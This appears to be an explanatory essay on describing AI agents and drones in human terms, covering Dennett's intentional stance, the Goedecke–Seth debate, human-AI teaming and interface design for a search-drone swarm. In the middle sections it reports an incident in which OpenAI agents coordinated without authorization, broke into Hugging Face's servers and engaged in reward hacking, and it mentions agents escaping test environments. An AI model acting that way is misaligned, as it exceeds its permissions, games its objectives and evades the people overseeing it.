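Staff who use that invoice software will probably still say it "thinks" a bill is a duplicate, just as an operator will say drone 4 is "trying" to reach the ridge. The accuracy of these descriptions matters for the search, because an operator who misjudges what a drone is trying to do will eventually expect it in the wrong place.

### Predicting a machine by its goals

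In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the classic defence of describing machines in human terms. He imagines playing chess against a computer and describes three ways to predict its next move. A player who takes the "physical stance" reasons from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature. A player who takes the "design stance" follows the steps of the program and assumes the machine will execute them correctly. Either would work in principle, but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in these ways. A player who takes the "intentional stance" assumes that the computer is rational, and asks what its goals are, what information it has and which move would best serve those goals.

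An operator can treat drone 4 in the same way. Anything that had to get back to base would turn back when its battery ran low, so the operator can expect the drone to do so without knowing its code.

This doesn't require the player to suppose that the computer has feelings, such as enjoyment of winning. A player who talks about the computer's stored information and goal settings, instead of its beliefs and desires, will make the same predictions. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) applies the term "intentional system" to anything that people can predict and explain by attributing beliefs and desires to it, "whatever its innards". Dennett grants that the method is a sort of anthropomorphism, but calls it "conceptually innocent" because it carries over only the ideas of rationality, perception and action.

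In a 2023 essay quoted by Crooked Timber (2023), Dennett warned against machines that pass for people. He called them "counterfeit people" and compared them to counterfeit money, which undermines the trust that a society depends on.

The method fails when the player is wrong about the machine's goals or information, or when the machine is badly designed or broken. Dennett therefore recommends changing stance to suit the job. An opponent can think about the computer's goals, but someone redesigning it should think about its program, and someone repairing it should think about its parts. If a drone can't climb because its rotor is cracked, thinking about what it wants won't reveal the crack. For some objects the method is pointless. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that people can attribute intentions to a hammer, but they learn nothing new about it by doing so.

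### From goals to human-likeness

*Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, a September blog post (Goedecke, 2026), argues that people predict AI agents better by treating them as human-like than by treating them as "stochastic parrots". That term is a dismissive name for programs that merely string together likely words.

Goedecke's main example is an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI communicated with one another without authorization and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and data. Some agents planned and others carried out the plans. Some gave up their own runs to help the group, and some argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke says that anyone who already thought of AI agents as broadly human-like could explain all these behaviours, but someone who saw them as ordinary programs would need a new theory for each.

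Goedecke's argument, like Dennett's, doesn't depend on these systems being conscious. People say that Amazon "wants" something, or that the chess program Stockfish is protecting its king, without thinking that either has feelings. They also say that Hamlet wants justice, although he exists only as words on a page.

The first two examples don't fully support Goedecke's conclusion. Stockfish protects its king, which shows that describing a machine by its goals is useful, as Dennett argued. But Stockfish isn't much like a person, and someone who expected it to tire or lose its nerve would predict it badly. A better reason to expect these models to be human-like is that companies train them on human writing and then deliberately give them a personality. They might pick up human habits that we wouldn't predict from rationality alone, such as giving in to an appeal to loyalty.

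Explaining the incident afterwards is also easier than predicting it. People may cooperate or refuse, and sacrifice themselves or save themselves, so a human-like description would have fitted almost anything the agents did. Goedecke offers some evidence of foresight, arguing that a writer who thought of AI in human-like terms was discussing coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, while some sceptics were still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025. But Goedecke admits that this comparison is partly unfair, since the sceptics could have been wrong about what AI would be able to do and still right that it isn't human-like. A fairer test would ask people with each view to forecast what agents will do in a new situation, then score the forecasts.

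Those forecasts would also need to be tested against a stronger alternative than the parrot explanation. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation attributed the agents' behaviour to extreme persistence on difficult tasks and to "reward hacking", which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. This design-stance explanation also leads to predictions. If the agents helped each other because of reward, they should stop once engineers retrain them so that helping earns nothing. The habit might last longer if they learnt it from human writing.

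### Seth's objection

The dispute began in late August 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the incident that described the agents as "civilizations" whose members felt frustration and died. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called it "dangerously misleading" the next day. Seth wrote that the agents don't experience time or anything else, and that they don't want things or figure things out. In his view, they simply follow their code, much as water runs downhill. Marcus (2026) reprints Seth's post at length in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

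Seth objects to two kinds of language. Calling the agents "giddy with excitement" attributes experience to them, which Dennett's argument from prediction does not support. Saying that an agent "discovered" something or "needed to figure out" something else may only describe what information it had and what it was doing with it, and Dennett's argument does support such descriptions. If Seth is right that only a conscious being can want anything, the operator can say instead that the drone has a "target state" and still predict the same flight path.

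The comparison with water also overlooks why goals are useful for prediction. Water that runs into a hollow stays there, but an agent that finds one route blocked may go back and try another, and someone who knows its goal can predict where the next attempt will lead. It isn't false to say the agent has a goal just because it runs on code, just as it isn't false to say people have plans because their brains follow the laws of physics.

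Seth says the language matters because it distracts attention from OpenAI's lax testing and containment, may lead people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. Only the second reason is directly about accuracy. The other two are about the language's effects, and even an accurate description can distract people.

According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Patel replied that the agents' behaviour made no sense without ideas such as intention and collaboration. That is a good defence of those two words, but not of "giddy". *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) quotes Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, on the opposite mistake. He argues that people who think of these systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive and less intelligent than they are. An engineer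 who makes that mistake may never check whether agents can escape a test environment.

Adrian de Wynter, whose June 2026 abstract appears in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism*, argues against inferring human qualities from a model's behaviour. De Wynter built and trained a simple neural network inside the video game *Age of Empires II*, and argues that a powerful enough system made of LEGO could show the same supposedly human attributes. This is a good reason to doubt that behaviour alone proves that a model has morals or understands language. It doesn't undermine Dennett's view, which allows the intentional stance toward any system, including one made of LEGO, if the stance predicts what the system will do.

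### Where the resemblance ends

The most practical objection for a team is that an agent can talk like a person and then fail as no person would. Even when GPT-5 passed for a person in the figure-describing task, its partners did much worse than partners of real people. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* defends describing language models in terms of beliefs and goals on the grounds that people can't, in practice, tell the models' output from human writing, but similar writing doesn't guarantee similar behaviour.

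Agents that learn by trial and error can behave even more strangely. Lyons and colleagues describe a program playing Pac-Man that ignored food beside it and moved towards a hostile ghost. In another game, agents learnt to spin their spacecraft as they flew. The spinning had no apparent purpose, but the agents still cooperated with a human who did the shooting. Odd behaviour harms a team only when a teammate has to predict or compensate for it.

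OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called modern AI "an alien mind" in a September 2026 essay, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026).

A false picture of how a machine works can still give good predictions for a long time. Suppose the drones' software detects patches of heat, but the operator thinks of each drone as a colleague looking for the walker. The two pictures usually lead to the same predictions, because a living person is warmer than the ground. But if drone 6 flies over a red jacket caught on a branch, it won't report the jacket, because the jacket isn't warm. A human colleague would report it at once, so the operator hears nothing and assumes there was nothing to see.

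This mistake came from assuming that the drone had a human colleague's wider purpose and common sense, not from taking the intentional stance. An operator who thought "it is looking for heat" would also have been describing the drone by a goal, but would have known that it might ignore a jacket. Human terms are most misleading when they lead people to make such assumptions without noticing.

Human terms may still be worth using. Suppose the operator has to predict what a drone will do 100 times during a search. Imagining what a colleague would do takes 2 seconds, and working it out from the status panel takes 20, so imagining a colleague saves 30 minutes. If this leads to two wrong predictions, it still saves time as long as each one wastes less than 15 minutes. Missing the jacket could do far more harm than that. But if the operator knows which ten predictions are risky and uses the panel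 for those, the shortcut still saves 27 minutes and avoids both mistakes. Training should teach operators where drones differ from people, which will help them more than a rule against saying "it thinks".

### What a teammate would need

Even a perfectly predictable drone might not be a teammate. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots fall short of what human teams require. According to McCarthy's (2024) review of the debate in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, their six requirements are that teammates share mental models and a common goal, put the group's needs before their own, value their dependence on one another, know and fulfil their roles, and trust each other.

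Drones could meet some of these. They can have roles, and their software can pursue the same goal as the operator. But a drone can put the group's needs first only if it has needs of its own. Trust, as Lyons and colleagues define it, involves accepting vulnerability, and it isn't clear what a drone has to lose. McCarthy notes that many researchers regard the lack of these abilities as temporary. That is reasonable for mental models, which have improved a great deal since 2007, but better software doesn't obviously give a drone anything at stake.

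The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to think of machines as tools rather than teammates. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that computers are never legally or morally responsible for anything. The US Air Force, for example, changed its term for drones from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" to make clear who was responsible. If a drone search for a missing walker goes wrong, the operator may have to answer to the walker's family. Accountability isn't mutual, because the drones can't answer to anyone.

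Shneiderman also thinks the idea of a teammate leads to worse designs, because designers copy human abilities and neglect what machines do better. One team had its rescue robot send written descriptions of what its camera saw, although a photograph would have given operators more detail in less time. This is a real problem, and it could easily arise in a drone search. But designers could fix it by having the machine send the photograph, which a teammate could do as well as a tool could.

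McCarthy describes critics who say that a machine can be a teammate of humans without being like a human, and that Shneiderman confuses the two. They also find the usual examples of tools, such as cameras and surgical robots, too simple. A surgeon guides a surgical robot's instruments from a console, while a drone swarm divides up a valley by itself. Shneiderman classes drones as remotely controlled devices even when they can hover or follow a route automatically, but that description fits a swarm less well.

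### Teams defined by shared work

One reply to Groom and Nass is that they ask for too much, because a team needs only interdependent work. Some researchers prefer to compare machines with working animals. A search dog and its handler depend on each other, since the dog tracks the scent and the handler decides where to look. People don't expect the dog to understand the search plan or explain its actions.

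The dog example shows that a teammate needn't have a human mind or be accountable, but a dog can be hurt, so the example doesn't show that a teammate can have nothing at stake. Drones count as teammates only if the definition rests on interdependence alone. They would meet that definition because the operator can't search the valley without them, and they can't decide where to send the rescue crew.

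An ordinary autopilot might also qualify as a teammate, since it keeps the plane steady for the pilot and depends on the pilot to set a heading. Lyons and colleagues class it as clearly a tool, because they also require agency, communication, shared mental models and an understanding of the machine's intent. They do not require accountability or having something to lose. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a review of definitions, is stricter in another respect, reserving "teaming" for very close interdependence combined with social bonding. Because these definitions differ, people may agree about everything the drones do and still disagree about whether they are teammates.

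Interdependence can at least make people feel that they are in a team. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tested this with 56 people in *Can computers be teammates?*. Those who were told that they and a computer depended on each other came to see it as part of their team. Nass later argued with Groom that robots fail as teammates. The two positions are compatible, because people can feel that they have a teammate even when the machine can't do what a teammate should. Groom and Nass worried about this mismatch because people who expect a human teammate react badly when the machine falls short.

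McCarthy describes a third group of researchers who avoid the words "tool" and "teammate" and measure what people and machines achieve together. In one study, chemists working alone made correct predictions about 66 per cent of the time and a machine about 72 per cent. When the chemists' intuition guided the machine's data-gathering, accuracy rose to about 76 per cent.

### Three questions, and a fourth

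A paper presented at BritCHI, a conference in London in November 2026, separates what an AI system can do, how people experience it and what responsibilities it should have, according to *Tool or Team-Mate?*, an account from RC Trust, the research centre where two of the paper's ten authors work. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments, but its distinction helps to sort out the arguments and explain why the debate keeps returning to the same points.

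Dennett and Goedecke mainly discuss what systems do, while Shneiderman's argument about accountability concerns who is responsible. A drone's skill at predicting its operator's needs does not answer that argument, and the drone's lack of legal responsibility does not show that "it is looking for heat" is a bad description. Shneiderman does not mind users calling their computers teammates, and objects mainly to designers who let the word guide their designs.

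Olson and Goedecke also address different questions about blame. Olson says that describing the agents as conspirators makes it easy to forget that OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act. Goedecke replies that if a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, everyone would still blame OpenAI. Goedecke is right that human terms don't excuse the company. But Olson is worried about what readers notice. Managers in certain firms caught fewer errors when the AI was called an employee, which gives that worry some support.

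Choosing a better word may not change how people behave. In *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025) found that people often treat conversational AI differently from how they say they regard it. Both common words can also mislead an organization. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) argues that "tool" implies that nothing about the organization needs rethinking, while "teammate" implies that people and agents can collaborate as equals.

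The three questions don't cover whether the agents feel anything, which is the question that most divides Seth and Patel. "How people experience it" refers to the people's experience, not the machine's. Goedecke thinks it isn't obvious that AI systems lack consciousness, while Seth is confident that they lack it. An operator can usually predict what a drone will do without knowing who is right. But if a drone could suffer, that would be a reason to keep it out of a dangerous ravine, even when sending it in would speed up the search.

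Being able to predict a system's behavior doesn't establish who is responsible for it either. Dennett points out that anyone can predict which way a mouse will run, with a cat at one hole and cheese at the other, by supposing that it wants the cheese and fears the cat. Nobody holds the mouse responsible for taking the cheese. People also predict what Amazon will do from what it wants, but they do hold it responsible, because the law lets them sue it and it has money to pay. Whether a drone can be held responsible likewise depends on what people can demand of it.

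If the search misses the walker, an inquiry might accurately conclude that drone 6 "was looking for heat" and "took the sector to be clear". It would still have to find out who decided the software should ignore a red jacket and why nobody looked at the pictures.

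## Which human-like features to build in

Drone 6 didn't flag the red jacket because its software searched only for heat. A friendlier voice wouldn't have prevented the mistake, but a report of "no heat detected" instead of silence might have, because the operator would have known that the software hadn't searched for clothing.

The main distinction for a designer is between features that convey the agent's ability, state or plan and features that only make it seem human. Some human-like features do both. TU Berlin's *Friend or Tool?* (2021), which explains the meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, gives the example of a robot whose eye movements show what it is processing. A person working beside the robot can use those movements to predict what it will do next. Eyes that only blink make the robot look alive without helping people predict its actions.

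A human-like feature is informative only if it varies with something the operator needs to know. Suppose 90 of every 100 drone reports are right, and the software adds "not sure" to six of the ten wrong ones and nine of the 90 right ones. A report with the warning has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, against about 5 per cent for a report without it. An operator with time to check 15 reports could check the ones with warnings, which include six of the ten wrong ones. Fifteen reports chosen at random would include only one or two. A cheerful greeting at the start of every report would not help the operator choose which to check, because each report would still have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

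### Nine features compared

The last column of the table concerns what people did and how well they performed, not how much they liked the feature.

| Feature | Possible benefit | Main risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Helps the operator tell drones apart | Encourages attachment to one machine | Weak: experiments changed other things along with the name |
| Voice | Reaches an operator who is watching a map | A pleasant voice hides poor information | Weak: one small puzzle study found no clear effect |
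| Appearance | Can show where a robot is looking or heading | People follow bad guidance | Moderate for the risk; no average gain in performance |
| Expressed emotion | May encourage people to keep asking questions | People protect the machine or trust it for its manner | Weak: the best result also involved clearer instructions |
| Status reports | Save questions and prevent wrong guesses | Too many interruptions | Moderate that accurate content helps; weak for the best timing |
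| Stated intentions | Let the operator correct a plan early | More to read, with nothing to decide | Mixed: people often like them without performing better |
| Stated confidence | Shows which reports to check | Misleads if it doesn't track accuracy | Mixed: depends on the task and on feedback |
| Apology after error | May stop people giving up after one mistake | Restores trust before anyone fixes the fault | Very weak: little direct evidence on performance |
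| Job title | Can make the agent's role clear | People check less and pass on responsibility | No average effect; some evidence of harm in firms with AI on the chart |

Much of the research on appearance and emotion measures only trust, and the results conflict. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, people gave higher trust ratings to medical chatbots that looked more human and replied with empathy. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, a counsellor's appearance had no significant effect on trust, and people found the machine-like version more authentic. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* cites a meta-analysis in which making agents more human-like had no significant effect on performance.

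Results for voice also conflict. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* describes several studies in which people trusted a system more with a voice than with text alone. But *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews two small healthcare studies in which people preferred text, partly because they found it easier to process. For a drone operator, the choice probably depends on the message. Speech suits an urgent alert, while text is better for coordinates that the operator may need to read twice.

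The same review covers two studies that varied when an error happened or how much was at stake, but not whether the system apologized. Their results conflict on whether early or late errors do more damage. Both found that trust can recover fairly quickly if the system then performs well, although one found that trust collapsed abruptly after errors in high-stakes systems. A designer who wants operators to keep using a drone after a mistake should therefore prioritize fixing the fault over wording the apology.

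### Showing how sure the machine is

Researchers have tested stated confidence more directly than any other feature as a way to calibrate reliance. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave each participant ten problems, chosen so that the AI got six right and four wrong. One experiment gave 100 participants visual puzzles, and another gave 80 participants logic questions from a law school admission test. Groups of 20 saw the AI's answer alone or with extra information, such as a written explanation or the AI's probability for each possible answer.

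| Task and information shown | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI's explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| Logic questions, answer alone | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Logic questions, AI's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |

Overall accuracy is 0.6 times the first rate plus 0.4 times the second. On the logic questions, explanations improved both rates, and people who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's 60 per cent accuracy. The explanations probably helped because readers could check each step of the argument against the question. Probabilities gave readers nothing to check and helped no more than the answer alone.

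On the visual puzzles, probabilities did slightly better than the other types of AI help, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The comparison is also imperfect because the explanations and probabilities came from different AI models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

An earlier experiment with 27 participants shows why designers shouldn't judge explanations by how confident they make people. Participants solved visual puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent after they saw the answer and was 49 per cent after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

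People can learn to interpret a misleading confidence score if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour in a set of moving dots. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so participants could rely only on the AI's stated confidence. The AI was right half the time, and participants learnt after each of 50 trials whether they had judged it correctly.

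With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten trials to 87 per cent in the last ten. They did about as well with an underconfident AI and with one whose confidence scores matched its accuracy. When the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, participants' accuracy reached only 69 per cent, and 44 per cent of them never really learnt the pattern.

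This is the most encouraging result for confidence displays, but a search gives operators much less feedback. If a drone marks a strip as clear when the missing walker is there, the operator may not find out for days. Operators would need to learn what the confidence scores mean by training on searches with known answers.

Without feedback, more detailed scores may not help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, with AI answers that were right half the time. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and the other three saw a score for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. People with word-by-word scores agreed with the AI more often than people with no scores (73 against 67 per cent). Those with step-by-step scores clicked on fewer links to check the answer. Accuracy was between 62 and 66 per cent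 in all four groups, with no significant differences.

The scores may have been poor, since the researchers deliberately used ordinary methods that often leave an AI overconfident. But the drop in checking suggests a risk with any display, that operators may treat a detailed breakdown of uncertainty as a check in itself and stop looking at the pictures.

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, reports marked 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes two studies in which better-calibrated scores did not reliably improve people's decisions, and offers a theory of why. A person often has information the AI lacks. If a drone's score of 90 per cent is an average of 98 per cent accuracy over open ground and 82 per cent over woodland, an operator who can see trees should lower it. But if the software has already allowed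 for the trees, an operator who lowers the score will count them twice. The display should therefore state what the score takes into account.

Expressing doubt in human-like wording may also have an advantage. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more effectively than "there is an uncertainty, but...". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) proposes basing an AI's expressions of doubt on how people communicate theirs. This could make doubt easier to notice, provided that the software says "I'm not sure" more often when it is wrong. Operators will learn to ignore the phrase if the software uses it just to sound polite.

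Some people may not respond much to an AI's confidence, however it is expressed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but the quality of its explanation made a substantial difference. Designers can instead use the confidence score to decide which reports need a person, so that operators don't have to interpret it. Cohen and Feng's team calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5 per cent instead of 60.5 if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top choice was well ahead, and the participant's answer had stood otherwise. They made this calculation after the experiment, so the rule needs a fresh test.

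### An interface for ten search drones

A reasonable design for the search in the valley would use a map, short text messages and a plain voice for urgent alerts. It would call the group "the search drones" and number them from 1 to 10 by the strip each one starts on, so drone 4 would start on strip 4. The numbers would tell the drones apart, as names such as Maverick would, and also show the operator where each drone started.

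| When | What the operator gets |
|---|---|
| Throughout | Each drone's position and battery, the ground searched so far and the time left |
| A drone fails | "Drone 5 lost. West half of strip 5 unsearched." |
| The plan changes | "Drones 2 and 3 going to the river next", with a button to change it |
| A drone detects something | The location and picture at once, and the drone's own classification after the operator's first judgement |
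| A drone finishes a strip | "Strip 6: no heat detected. Clothing not checked. Under trees, misses about 3 people in 10." |

The permanent display is based on the needs that *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) identifies for a similar task, including the positions of working robots and the time remaining. The paper also lists the target's position, but nobody knows where the walker is, so the map shows the unsearched ground instead.

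The interface announces a lost drone because the operator may not notice that one is missing. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes an experiment on noticing such losses, in which one drone vanishes from a moving swarm and the viewer has to report its colour. It also notes that software could often flag a real failure automatically.

*Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these ideas with 31 people guiding 20 simulated robots on a tablet. The screen showed disabled robots in light blue and trapped ones in yellow, and users tapped the map to mark dangerous ground. Most of the swarm survived in nearly 94 per cent of the tasks, and more than half the robots reached the target in nearly 67 per cent. People could therefore use the interface, but the study did not compare it with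 another one, so we can't tell how much the design contributed to these results.

The miss rate in the last message matters because two strips with no detections may not be equally safe to leave. Suppose each strip starts with a 20 per cent chance of containing the walker, and drones miss 30 per cent of people under trees but 5 per cent of people in the open. After a search with no detection, the chance is still about 7 per cent for a wooded strip but only about 1 per cent for an open one, so a second pass should start in the woods. If the screen marked both strips "clear", the operator wouldn't know which to search first.

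Holding back the drone's classification keeps it from influencing the operator's first look at the picture. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who saw misleading AI advice before making a judgement had 42 per cent lower odds of being right than those with no AI. Those who judged first did about as well as those with no AI, although the two groups also followed different review procedures. Judging first takes a few extra seconds, so the operator should be able to skip it when the picture plainly shows a person.

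If the search ends without finding the walker, the interface should rank the strips by the chance that the walker is still there and show which pictures the operator opened, so that the search leader can decide where to look again. If a second pass finds the walker in strip 6, the useful message is "Drone 6 missed a person. Its camera fogged at 14:10. Strip 7 needs another search", because drone 6 searched strip 7 next. Adding "sorry" would do no harm, but a person still needs to apologize to the family.

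### Who answers for the result

According to Krass, Wiles and colleagues hold that the people who deploy an AI are responsible for errors. One way to apply this is to pair each agent with a named person and set a standard for reviewing its work. For the drones, the search leader would answer for closing a strip, the operator for checking the reports that the standard covers, and a named engineer for the miss rates on the screen. The ALEX-3 experiment tested how a label affects checking but did not test this remedy.

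The operator has to be able to meet the standard. If ten drones each send two pictures a minute and each picture takes six seconds to inspect, one operator would need two hours to check the pictures from an hour of searching. Making that operator responsible for every picture would assign blame without making the search safer. A workable standard might require the operator to check every possible detection and a sample of pictures from the woods, and a second reviewer to check the rest.

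Giving the swarm a job title would add nothing to this arrangement, and it could make the rest of the crew feel easy to replace. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that putting AI on the organization chart has this effect.

### Training the operator

Proposals for soldiers give training as much weight as design. Johnson (2023) argued that military agents must behave predictably and communicate their purposes well, but acknowledged that much of the discussion was "necessarily conceptual and speculative". In *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, Johnson (2024) added that armed forces should teach personnel about the benefits and risks of anthropomorphism, train operators to guard against complacency, and use exercises to prepare for communications failures.

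These proposals are sensible, but Johnson didn't test them, and neither did Cappuccio and colleagues, who make a similar case for training. A lecture on anthropomorphism may do little, because the soldiers who grew attached to their robots already knew the robots were tools. Practice with a failing drone would probably teach more. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* recommends practising when to override an AI, and holding reviews afterwards to update the software and the team's procedures.

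Researchers have begun to test training for human-AI teams. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (March 2026) investigates whether people can efficiently learn the teamwork skills they need with AI agents. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of learning an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner. People who had early guidance on using the AI's help worked with it much more robustly than people who learnt at their own pace, and their teams tended to score higher. This supports guided practice over leaving operators to learn alone, but it doesn't show that guidance makes people better at catching a machine's mistakes.

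### How to test a feature

A design team testing a friendly voice should change only the voice and keep the timing and volume of the messages the same. To test a feature that adds information, such as a miss rate, the team should compare messages with and without it and count the time spent reading as part of the effect.

The team also needs to check whether the feature changed what people attributed to the machine. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, people rated the machine-like counsellor as more human-like than the version designed to look human. McCarthy suggests varying an agent's features and measuring both teammate-likeness and each person's general tendency to anthropomorphize, which is fairly stable. This could show whether a voice helps some operators and misleads others.

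Tests must include trials in which the agent fails, because a cue that makes people accept everything will seem to work well if the agent is always right. If drones are right 95 per cent of the time, 20 ordinary trials would contain about one failure, so the team has to add more. It should then weight the results by how often drones fail in real searches. Suppose a voice raises acceptance of right reports from 80 to 90 per cent but lowers correction of wrong ones from 50 to 30 per cent. The voice would reduce accuracy from 68 to 66 per cent in a test where drones are right 60 per cent of the time, but increase it from about 79 to 87 per cent in searches where they are right 95 per cent of the time.

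That calculation assumes people would behave the same way with fewer failures, but they may become less watchful. It also counts all errors equally. In those searches, the voice would raise the number of uncorrected wrong reports from 25 to 35 in every 1,000. The team should decide before the test whether that increase is acceptable. It probably isn't if the wrong reports include missed walkers.

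Researchers often collect only ratings, which can't settle such questions. Of the 33 studies Abramson and colleagues reviewed, 24 measured trust only by asking people about it. A drone test should also measure results, including how many of the drones' mistakes operators correct. It would need about 290 operators for each version, if each flies one search, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the search success rate from 70 to 80 per cent.

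Few teams can run that many flights, so most of the testing will have to be done in simulation. A smaller trial in the valley can then check whether the results hold up outdoors. To know the right answers in that trial, the team should hide heated dummies under the trees and in the open, along with a few cold red jackets.
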